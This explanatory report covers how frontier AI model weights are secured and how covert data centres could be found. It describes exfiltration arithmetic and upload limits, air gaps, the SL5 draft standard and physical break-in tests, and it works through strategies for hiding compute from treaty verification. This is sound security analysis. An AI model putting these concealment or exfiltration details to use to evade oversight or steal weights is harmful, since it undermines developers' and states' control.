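Outsiders can locate data centres without secret sources, as Epoch AI's researchers have done. They start with news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, which may give only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

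Once they have the location, they check older satellite images to see when land clearing began and when the roofs went on. They then buy sharper images, ideally at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, and count the cooling units and their fans. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they focus on cooling because it is a good guide to how much power a site uses.

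To get from fans to power, Epoch AI compared the size and fan count of hundreds of cooling products with their published capacities. It can then estimate the capacity of a unit from a photograph and apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

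At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

Finally, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the site can power by dividing its IT power by about 1.74 times the power of one chip. The multiplier accounts for the rest of the server and the network. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents.

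The actual cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's prediction. In practice, predictions have been closer, between 77% and 118% of reference values. The researchers tuned the model partly on those values, so it may do worse on a new site. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a large error. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for its size. Having several sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

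In November 2025, the database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The remainder isn't necessarily hidden, because the researchers give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024.

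Outside estimates of AI computing capacity have blind spots. Many sites under 100 MW get little press and could add up to a lot of capacity. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Even a perfect estimate of a building's capacity does not show who is using it.

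Most of the sites in the database belong to owners who were not trying to hide them from satellites, so the 46% figure does not show how likely a deliberately hidden site is to be found. On the other hand, Epoch AI is a small organisation using images anyone can buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A major intelligence service can buy both the images and the model, and add its own satellites, intercepted communications and informants.

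### One large site or twenty small ones

The processors in a site that draws 1 GW turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which the site must remove as fast as they produce it or they will fail. Removing it entirely by evaporating water would take roughly 400 litres a second, or 35,000 tonnes a day. The site would need about 33 cooling towers like those in Omaha, with 66 fans in total. The owner could hide the fans under a canopy, but the warm air would still have to escape, and a heat-sensing camera might detect it.

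By Epoch AI's formulas, a 1 GW site with a PUE of 1.2 has about 833 MW for computing, enough for some 400,000 chips rated at 1.2 kilowatts each. The site would cost around $30 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of unaccounted-for chips at no more than about a million. That limit is more than twice what the site would need, so chip records alone can't yet rule out a hidden gigawatt site. An investigator would have to combine those records with evidence of power use, heat and construction.

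The owner could split the same capacity into twenty sites of 50 MW. Each would need only about two towers of the Omaha type and would fall below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI starts to worry about missing sites. But 50 MW is five times the size at which Clymer's classifier recognised every data centre in its sample, so an analyst could probably identify each building as a data centre. It would be harder to work out that these twenty, among hundreds of similar ones, were all training the same model. Splitting the capacity would also require twenty sets of permits and twenty construction crews.

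Dispersal also slows training. In the standard method, each group of processors works on different data, and then all the groups combine their proposed adjustments to the weights before the next step begins. If the groups are at different sites, the adjustments have to cross long-distance fibre instead of the short, very fast links within one building.

If a step takes *c* seconds of computing and *x* seconds of exchange, and the two don't overlap, the processors are busy for *c* ÷ (*c* + *x*) of the time. Suppose the adjustments take up one terabyte and the link carries one terabit a second, so each exchange takes 8 seconds. With 32 seconds of computing per step, the processors are busy 80% of the time, and twenty 50 MW sites do as much computing as a single 800 MW site.

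If the sites exchange results only every tenth step, the share rises to 98%. But each site's copy of the model drifts from the others between exchanges, so training may need more steps to reach the same result. These numbers are illustrative, and real systems can compress the data or exchange some of it while computing continues.

Published claims about training AI across many sites are hard to check. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities, activated in December 2025, achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim is unverified and Introl is a vendor, so this is weak evidence of how efficiently a frontier model can be trained this way. However, Baker and colleagues list the growing success of decentralised training as one reason hidden clusters are difficult to find.

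### Underground, underwater or in disguise

An owner could also hide a data centre underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed containers on the seabed. It estimates that this would require 150 to 200 MW of power, which an undersea cable can easily carry.

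The sea can hide a data centre's heat well. By one estimate, a current of about 0.17 metres per second would carry away 200 MW while warming the surface by no more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. The estimate assumes a cluster 100 metres wide, with the heat mixing into the top 10 metres of water. At 1 GW, a cluster of the same width would need a current of about 0.83 metres per second. In a calm lake, even 150 MW could warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm layer is shallow.

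Listening works a little better than looking for heat. A data centre's transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor might detect this from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone wouldn't identify a data centre.

Maintenance is the larger problem for the owner. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging, cleaning or replacing a part, which they can't easily do on the seabed. Construction is also conspicuous, because only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a seabed data centre would need.

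Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites and sites disguised as ordinary industrial buildings would be easier ways to evade a treaty than underwater sites. Technicians can walk into both, and lorries can deliver the equipment in normal shipments. They analyse underwater sites in detail but give the alternatives only a paragraph, without similar calculations, so their case against underwater sites is more convincing than their case for the alternatives.

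A mine would hide a data centre from satellites, and the owner could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. They also suggest that an owner could generate power secretly. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. A 1 GW site would need several such reactors and would still have to bring its heat to the surface through vents or water pipes.

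Disguise works best if the cover business uses electricity the way a data centre does. A data centre runs at a nearly constant load, while power use in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. Cryptocurrency mines also run at a nearly constant load, and the US government has identified 137 of them, the largest drawing up to 500 MW. Someone watching the power grid could mistake an AI data centre for one of these mines.

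Hiding a given amount of computing will get easier as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, work that takes 130 MW now would take about 12 MW in five years, close to the limit for Clymer's classifier. But the power capacity of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier will therefore have more power use to hide each year, even as hiding becomes easier for a state content with an older level of capability.

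### How long a secret might last

Suppose a secret site has the same chance *h* of being discovered each month. The probability that it is still secret after *t* months is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 5% a month, 29% of such sites would still be secret after two years. At 2% a month, 62% would be. Both rates are illustrative, not measured.

Even a small monthly risk of discovery adds up during construction. Developers now build the largest sites, from empty land to operation, in a little under two years. If an enemy had a 5% chance of finding each site in any given month, it would have found about 70% of them by around the time they opened.

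The monthly chance of discovery, *h*, is unlikely to stay constant. A site is easiest to notice while workers are clearing land and delivering equipment. If *h* were 5% for the first 18 months and 1% afterwards, the site would have a 26% chance of still being secret after five years, compared with less than 5% if *h* stayed at 5% throughout. An owner therefore gains most by concealing the construction, although later events such as an expansion could raise the risk again.

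If the capacity is instead split equally among twenty small sites, each with an independent 0.5% monthly chance of discovery, the same formula gives a 9% chance that all twenty are still secret after two years, compared with 29% for one large site. To match that 29%, each small site would need a monthly chance of about 0.25%. But the owner may not need all twenty to stay secret. On average about 18 still would be, and an enemy who had found the other two would know about only a tenth of the capacity. Dispersal fails much faster if the sites share a supplier, a builder or an unusual design, because finding one then helps to find the rest.

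Neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Teague and colleagues estimate how long a search for a covert site would take. In two cases covered by the news, Applied Digital's location became public within about seven months, and officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, kept a $1 billion Meta project hidden for more than a year, according to Wisconsin Watch. If the average time to discovery were seven to twelve months, the monthly chance of discovery would be roughly 8% to 14%.

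That range is a poor guide to a serious attempt at secrecy. It leaves out every site that nobody has discovered, which makes discovery look too quick, and both companies always meant to announce their projects. The range may also overstate how long these sites stayed secret, because a foreign intelligence service may have known about them long before the residents did and would have had no reason to say so.

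### How China's case differs

A Chinese intelligence service looking for American sites can start with the permits, power filings and local news that Epoch AI uses. Outsiders searching in China usually have less information, because permit documents may not be online and substations are often indoors. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributed 1.12 million of those to China.

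Outsiders can still estimate the capacity of some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate draws on satellite images and company disclosures, so it doesn't show that Epoch AI could have found the site if Huawei had tried to hide it. The site's power use suggests that China's own chips make data centres harder to hide. It uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly one and a half times what a cluster of real H100s would need, so it gives off correspondingly more heat for the same computing capacity.

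A state can also put a data centre inside a complex that already has a reason to be secret. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that China could do this at a military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, where the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction. The article offers no evidence that a data centre is there. Heavy security and digging would look normal at a military headquarters, so an analyst could infer little from either. A power supply of several hundred megawatts and the cooling to match would be harder to explain.

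## Cutting the computers off from outside networks

Even when a site's location is known, its owner can make its computers hard to reach. A remote thief needs a path to the machine that holds the weights, and network isolation narrows or removes that path. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, some experts believe that today's commercial security products cannot defend an internet-connected system against a state. If they are right, a developer that fears an intelligence service has to take its weights off the internet and find another way to do the work that relied on the connection.

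### From firewall to air gap

The weakest common form of isolation is a firewall, which blocks messages that break a list of rules. A firewall can let staff reach the web while refusing connections from outside, so almost every company has one. But the rules are software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall can take it over and change the rules, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026).

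A guard is stricter because it opens each file or message and checks the contents before passing it on, so it can reject a document in the wrong format or a program posing as a picture. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that ordinary commercial products generally lack this kind of filtering. Guards also run software, so they can have flaws.

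A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A typical one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends can't reverse the flow. But the receiver also can't acknowledge a message or ask the sender to resend a lost one. Most internet software depends on such replies, so engineers have to adapt it.

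Two classic models in computer security explain what a one-way link guarantees. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even when an attacker has compromised it. Under the Biba model, if a trusted system receives nothing from less trusted ones, they cannot corrupt it. A diode pointing into a training site therefore stops the weights from leaving by that link but lets poisoned data in, while one pointing out keeps attackers from entering by that link but could let the weights out.

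A chatbot has to receive questions and send answers. If its owner installs one diode for each direction, traffic flows both ways again and neither guarantee holds for the system as a whole. But the diodes separate the incoming and outgoing paths, so the owner can inspect or limit each one.

An air gap removes the link to outside networks altogether, so people carry data in and out on drives. *Implementing Data Diodes* cautions that many devices their owners call air-gapped are not completely isolated, because somebody needs to exchange data with them.

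### What still has to cross

OpenAI made a similar complaint in a May 2024 post about secure infrastructure for AI. It called "airgap" an underspecified term that understates the design work and trade-offs in services that have to be connected. It preferred "flexible network isolation", which would let AI systems work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks.

The complaint about the word "air-gapped" is fair, because it covers both a network that receives a drive every hour and a safer one that has received nothing for a year. OpenAI also earns its money from an online service, so it had a commercial reason to resist a strict rule. Its objection is weaker for a training site, which doesn't serve customers. The owner of either kind of site has to decide what may cross the gap, how often, and who checks it.

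Training data is the largest thing brought into an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues propose that all outside data arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools would look for content meant to corrupt or mislead a model, and anything they flagged would stay in quarantine until a person reviewed it. If a developer brought in a billion documents and the tools flagged one in a thousand, reviewing the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about eight working years. The draft standard allows reviewers to check only a sample, which saves time but relies more on the tools. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

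Software also has to be brought in, because an isolated computer doesn't download its own security fixes. A flaw already fixed elsewhere stays open until someone installs the update, but the update could contain malicious code. The draft standard requires the developer to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs next to the weights. The signature lets the machine check that the code hasn't changed since it was approved, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the testers missed.

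Repairs are harder to postpone. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, and at that rate technicians and spare parts would regularly have to cross the boundary of an isolated site. The draft standard calls for inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Removing broken parts is also a risk, since a faulty storage drive may still hold data.

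Results also have to leave the isolated network for the site to be useful. Most are small, such as test scores, charts and answers to questions. The exception is a finished model that the developer wants to sell as an online service, because a copy of its weights has to leave too. The developer then has to protect that copy by other means.

### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

The best-known attack on an isolated network used these ordinary crossings. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, where the control computers had no internet connection. Researchers and journalists widely attribute the program to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

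Stuxnet could travel on removable drives. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations in Iran, and Kaspersky, another security company, later identified them as industrial firms, several of which worked on control systems. Stuxnet therefore probably entered the plant through suppliers or contractors who had good reason to connect their equipment there and may not have known they were carrying it. Once inside, the program needed no instructions from outside. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

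The Stuxnet attack on Natanz shows that an air gap can fail to prevent sabotage, but an air gap may still prevent the theft of a model. Stuxnet was a program of roughly half a megabyte, and the attackers only had to get it into the facility. Someone stealing a frontier model would have to get terabytes out, millions of times as much data, past guards who may be looking for drives.

Besides people and drives, Nevo lists side channels as a way for data to leave an isolated site. These are unintended leaks, such as the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Disconnecting the network doesn't stop these leaks, so isolated sites also need shielding.

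### The SL5 Standard

RAND's 2024 description of Security Level 5 is too general to build from. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), existing standards were of limited help because they were not written for AI training sites. The think tank treats these sites as a separate class because they concentrate so much value in one place.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an attempt to supply the detail. Its listed authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor named only as Guy. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to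 operate at SL5 continuously before then.

The published version is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. The authors wrote it as a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already follow. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the acknowledgements, but the authors note that this doesn't imply endorsement. NIST gave Thiergart a slot to present the draft at a workshop in July, which shows official interest but doesn't make the draft a government standard (NIST, 2026).

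NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from the same month, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing sites and makes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft focuses on the computing environment, including who has access to it and how it stores data.

Thiergart and colleagues would require an air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, for all development, training and internal use of the most important models. The isolated network could still join several data centres and offices, including one in San Francisco, so that researchers don't have to move to a remote site. Every site on the network would have to meet the same physical security standard.

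Lines between these sites run through territory the developer does not control, so everything sent along them has to be encrypted. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row at each end, made by different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data. If an enemy has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to break each device, and the weaknesses are independent, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 10,000. That chance is much higher if both suppliers bought the same faulty chip. The US government and its contractors have access to more highly certified devices, which the draft suggests using if the government will cooperate.

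The weights get further isolation in what the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave is a separate air-gapped network within the larger one and contains only the systems that must handle the weights directly, such as those for training a model, running it or examining its internal workings. No one may write code interactively inside an enclave, so researchers develop their code outside and submit it for testing and signing. Experiments that a model designs and programs itself also run outside, in confined environments with few privileges.

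The enclaves are not completely sealed, because code has to go in and answers have to come out. The draft therefore uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Anything too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard.

This design suits a developer that uses its best model mostly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues had that case in mind, and they expect that once AI systems can do most AI research, a model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. The design suits companies less well today, because they earn money by letting millions of people use their best models. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer could run models at SL5 at all. She guessed that most leading developers were then only completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

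The deadline may also be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, without a change of course, AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave must fit inside one facility. A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. This rule creates the draft's largest unsolved problem, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres.

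The adjustments that such sites exchange take up about as much space as the weights. In the earlier example, each step took 32 seconds of computing, and one terabyte of adjustments crossed a very fast link in 8 seconds. If an enclave could send out only one megabit a second, sending the same terabyte would take 93 days.

A courier would be far quicker. A drive holding that terabyte and arriving after 12 hours moves data at an average of about 185 megabits a second, though none of the data can be used until the drive arrives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange adjustments once a day by drive during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This kind of training may suit the arrangement better than others because each site can spend much of its time generating attempts on its own. With steps of 32 seconds, however, each site would take 2,700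 steps between deliveries, and the copies of the model could diverge considerably.

The authors would relax the rule if someone showed that long-distance links between enclaves could be made safe. They doubt that even several encryption devices in a row would be enough against the strongest states, and they have asked for evidence either way. Even if the encryption held, a link fast enough for training could send out the whole model in seconds if an attacker gained control of what goes into it.

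Until someone solves this, isolation and location secrecy conflict. Dividing a gigawatt of computing among twenty sites helps to hide and protect it, but the single-facility rule would push the owner to put it all in one place. A developer that fears missiles more than hackers might reasonably choose differently from one that fears hackers more.

### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. It relies on the weights being far larger than most of what a research site needs to send out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. The defender doesn't have to recognise the attack or know which computers are compromised.

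Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea for AI models in a 2024 essay, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He suggested that a limit might protect the weights even if an attacker had totally compromised the servers that run the model. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

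| Outbound rate | Time to move 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 16 megabits (2 megabytes) a second | 11.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 5 kilobits a second | About 100 years |

At the fastest rate in the table, a security team would have almost no time to react to an alarm, but at 1 megabit a second it would have six months to notice the transfer. A research site could probably work within that limit, since it allows more than 10 gigabytes a day, enough for a large number of charts and test scores.

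A busy public service needs a higher limit on outgoing data because its ordinary output is so large. If it sends out 2 megabytes of text a second, or some 330,000 English words, the limit has to be at least that high. An attacker who could replace all of that text with pieces of the weights would have the whole model in under 12 days. To avoid notice, the attacker would more likely replace only a small share of the text, which would take longer.

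A commenter on Greenblatt's essay calculated how long it would take to leak a model of 0.64 terabytes if every user session leaked 128 bytes. At 10 million sessions a month, leaking the whole model would take more than 40 years, but at a billion sessions a month it would take about five months. The reply in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* was that a company's total output is probably similar in size to the weights of its best model. If so, an upload limit is worth having but leaves little room for error.

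The owner can make theft slower by compressing the text before it leaves, because language compresses very well, generally better than weights do. If the service shrank its output to a tenth, the limit could fall to 0.2 megabytes a second and the theft would take 116 days. *Haiku to Opus* proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, and the weaker model would write the full text for the user. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, so even many of them would reveal almost nothing of the weights.

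*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, by Brown and Mazeika, found that thieves could compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss. An owner who wants the full 185 days would therefore need an upload limit of about 60 kilobits a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of the same threat, still ranks upload limits among the "most straightforward and effective defenses".

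*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, applies similar arithmetic to air gaps. It considers a data centre whose owner might have hidden a transmitter inside the servers. Stopping all leaks would be very expensive, so it proposes tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, and the connection would be too slow to link the site with others for ordinary training.

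Some developers already use egress limits. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed them among the safeguards protecting its model Claude Opus 4 from non-state attackers. The company expected eventually to set limits low enough to make "exfiltrating model weights before being detected" very difficult, according to an extract from its announcement, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. This forecast depends on detection as well as on the limits, because an attacker could still steal the model through a slow leak that nobody noticed.

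The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. It doesn't set a figure, because that depends on the size of the model and the owner's view of the threat. It also suggests ways to send less data out, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave.

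A limit on outgoing data does little to protect anything smaller than the weights. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would pass through a link of 1 megabit a second in less than a tenth of a second. The model's answers are also valuable, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them. The limit applies only to the network, so the owner still has to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

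### RAND's secure inference data centres

A model is hardest to isolate when people outside the site need to use it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes a special building for such models. These buildings would run trained models to get answers (inference) but would not train new ones, and RAND intends them to meet SL5.

The design divides the site into separate parts and uses data diodes to fix the direction in which information flows. Engineers would keep each part as simple as possible. They would check the critical components and the rules for communication between parts with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design behaves as specified. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers try. But a proof can't rule out that a factory will build a component differently from the design,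 or that information will leak in a way the specification doesn't cover.

Such proofs are feasible when the hardware is simple. Nobody can realistically prove much about a modern general-purpose processor with billions of transistors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that a dedicated chip, which runs models and does little else, is an easier target, but it warns that hardware protection is not a complete solution.

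In March 2026 Steve Comer of RAND and the engineer William Young presented a very similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026). They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data centre had to perform, and cut every step and feature it could do without. They saw limited promise in the usual method of adding protections to a general-purpose data centre. Their slides give five design choices, each with practical consequences for users.

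| Matter | Comer and Young's choice | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | No constant live service |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No web browsing, and new models arrive slowly |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | An ordinary cloud site won't do |
| Material | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer repairs and upgrades |
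| People | Very few on site | Faults may last longer |

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and trial deployments. The constraints would in practice rule out training, fast-moving research and most commercial services, including public chatbots and agents that work on the web.

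RAND also claims that builders could start now with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The new claim is narrower, however, because it covers only a site that runs finished models for a few users, and RAND advises starting with detailed design and prototypes. Until someone builds such a site and lets skilled attackers try to break in, its security can be judged only by the quality of its design.

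### Models on isolated government networks

Governments already run AI models on networks disconnected from the internet, usually to protect their own data rather than the developer's weights. An intelligence agency, for example, can't type secrets into a public chatbot, so it needs to run the model on its own network. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped systems because cloud services raise concerns about the security, privacy and control of the user's data.

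Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had installed a version of GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them, so that their secrets would not end up in the model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for work on nuclear security and other subjects. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it said were already in use at the highest levels of US national security. In late February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models on the Defense Department's classified network.

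These announcements come mostly from the companies and reveal little about how the installations work. They are reasonable evidence that a capable model can run without the internet. This is unsurprising, because a finished model needs only its weights, software and processors. Suppliers sell the equipment as a standard product. Oracle, for example, offers governments racks of cloud hardware, with GPUs, that run without an internet connection.

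Deployments of AI models on classified government networks are only weak evidence that isolation would protect the weights from a determined state. A classified network may link many buildings and thousands of users, any of whom could be a spy. The developer also has less control over a model installed there, because it may not be able to monitor how people use the model or fix problems quickly. The developer usually keeps another copy of the model, or a closely related model, on servers that the public can use, and a thief could attack those servers instead.

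## The guarded building and its location

Disconnecting the computers from outside networks forces a thief to come to the building or recruit someone who works there. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a storage drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, so an air gap achieves little if people can walk in and out freely. Physical isolation makes it harder to get in, carry something out, tamper with the equipment or pick up the signals it gives off.

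### From the fence to the rack

The outermost protection is standoff, the distance between the target and the nearest point an attacker can freely reach. The peak pressure from an explosion depends on the distance divided by the cube root of the weight of explosive, so a building twice as far away can withstand a bomb eight times as heavy. But standoff needs a lot of land. A square site of 440 acres, the size of Project Cumulus in Missouri, needs a fence 5.3 kilometres long. Adding 500 metres of empty ground on every side would triple the land and lengthen the fence to 9.3 kilometres.

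Outdoor equipment often has the greatest need for distance from the site's perimeter. In April 2013, gunmen outside the fence of the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, fired on it and damaged 17 transformers. An AI campus with its own substation is exposed to the same kind of attack, though a solid wall can at least block an attacker's view of the equipment.

Fences and locks mostly buy time for the guards. An intruder fails if

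time from alarm to guards' arrival < time the remaining barriers take to get through

Thiergart and colleagues take their response times from American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if the protected material lies open in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Operators can't lock a running server in such a container, so the 5-minute limit is probably the relevant one for a data centre. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in that time, so the guards have to be on the site or very close to it. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time guards.

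The SL5 draft divides the site inside the fence into red zones and black zones. A red zone holds any system that can reach the protected models or secrets over the network, including the researchers' terminals. A black zone, which could include the reception desk and canteen, has no network path to those models or secrets. People enter a red zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind someone else.

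At least two people with the company's highest clearance must be present in a red zone at all times. Someone with that clearance must continuously escort anyone else who enters, including a manufacturer's repair technician, and the company logs what the escorted person does. An escort is only useful if they understand the work. Someone watching a technician replace a network card can see that the technician did nothing else, but can't tell whether the new card is genuine.

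The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from red zones. Staff must connect everything by cable and disable or remove any wireless parts. The ban makes it harder to photograph a screen and makes any radio signal from inside suspicious.

The last barrier is the chip. Data has to be unencrypted while a processor works on it, so an attacker with access to the hardware could try to read it there. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and suggests they could then erase their secrets. Manufacturers of today's commercial AI chips don't claim that the chips protect against physical attacks, and new security features take years to develop. A developer that wants such chips by 2028 has to influence their design well before then.

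### What hired intruders found

Some owners test these barriers by paying people to break in. One September, a tester named Alex Leithiser slipped through a small gap in the barbed-wire fence around a data centre in the American South, according to The Information. He changed clothes in case the guards were looking for him, and left without being caught. The guards stopped his colleague, who had chatted with smokers outside and tried to follow them in.

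Korolov's *Bugs in the data center* (2022) reports that testers from NetSPI, a Minneapolis security firm, got into a data centre in less than a week by posing as pest controllers. The client owned several shared data centres. NetSPI's *Not Your Average Bug Bounty*, which appears to describe the same test, attributes the testers' success to an email, a shirt and a sticker.

When Claranet (2025), another testing firm, scouted a client's site, it found a fence panel with its bolts on the outside and several places the cameras didn't cover. One of these blind spots was beside an automatic gate that stayed open long enough for someone to follow a vehicle through. Construction work on the site gave the testers a ready excuse for being there.

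These accounts can't show how often intruders succeed, because testing firms have good reason to publicise their successes. The sites were ordinary commercial ones, and no account describes anyone reaching a frontier model's weights. But the testers worked in small teams with simple props, while a state can spend years on a single target. The interlocking doors in the SL5 draft would probably have stopped the man who followed the smokers, even if the guards had missed him. They might not stop a pest controller with a convincing appointment. Staff would need to confirm his visit with the real company and then escort him.

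### SCIF rules and the SL5 draft

Much of this design is based on US rules for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that the US government has accredited for handling highly classified intelligence. The governing order is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010. The technical standard under it, *ICS 705-1* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, applies to US intelligence agencies. A private AI developer doesn't have to follow this standard for its own models, but Thiergart and colleagues borrow large parts of it.

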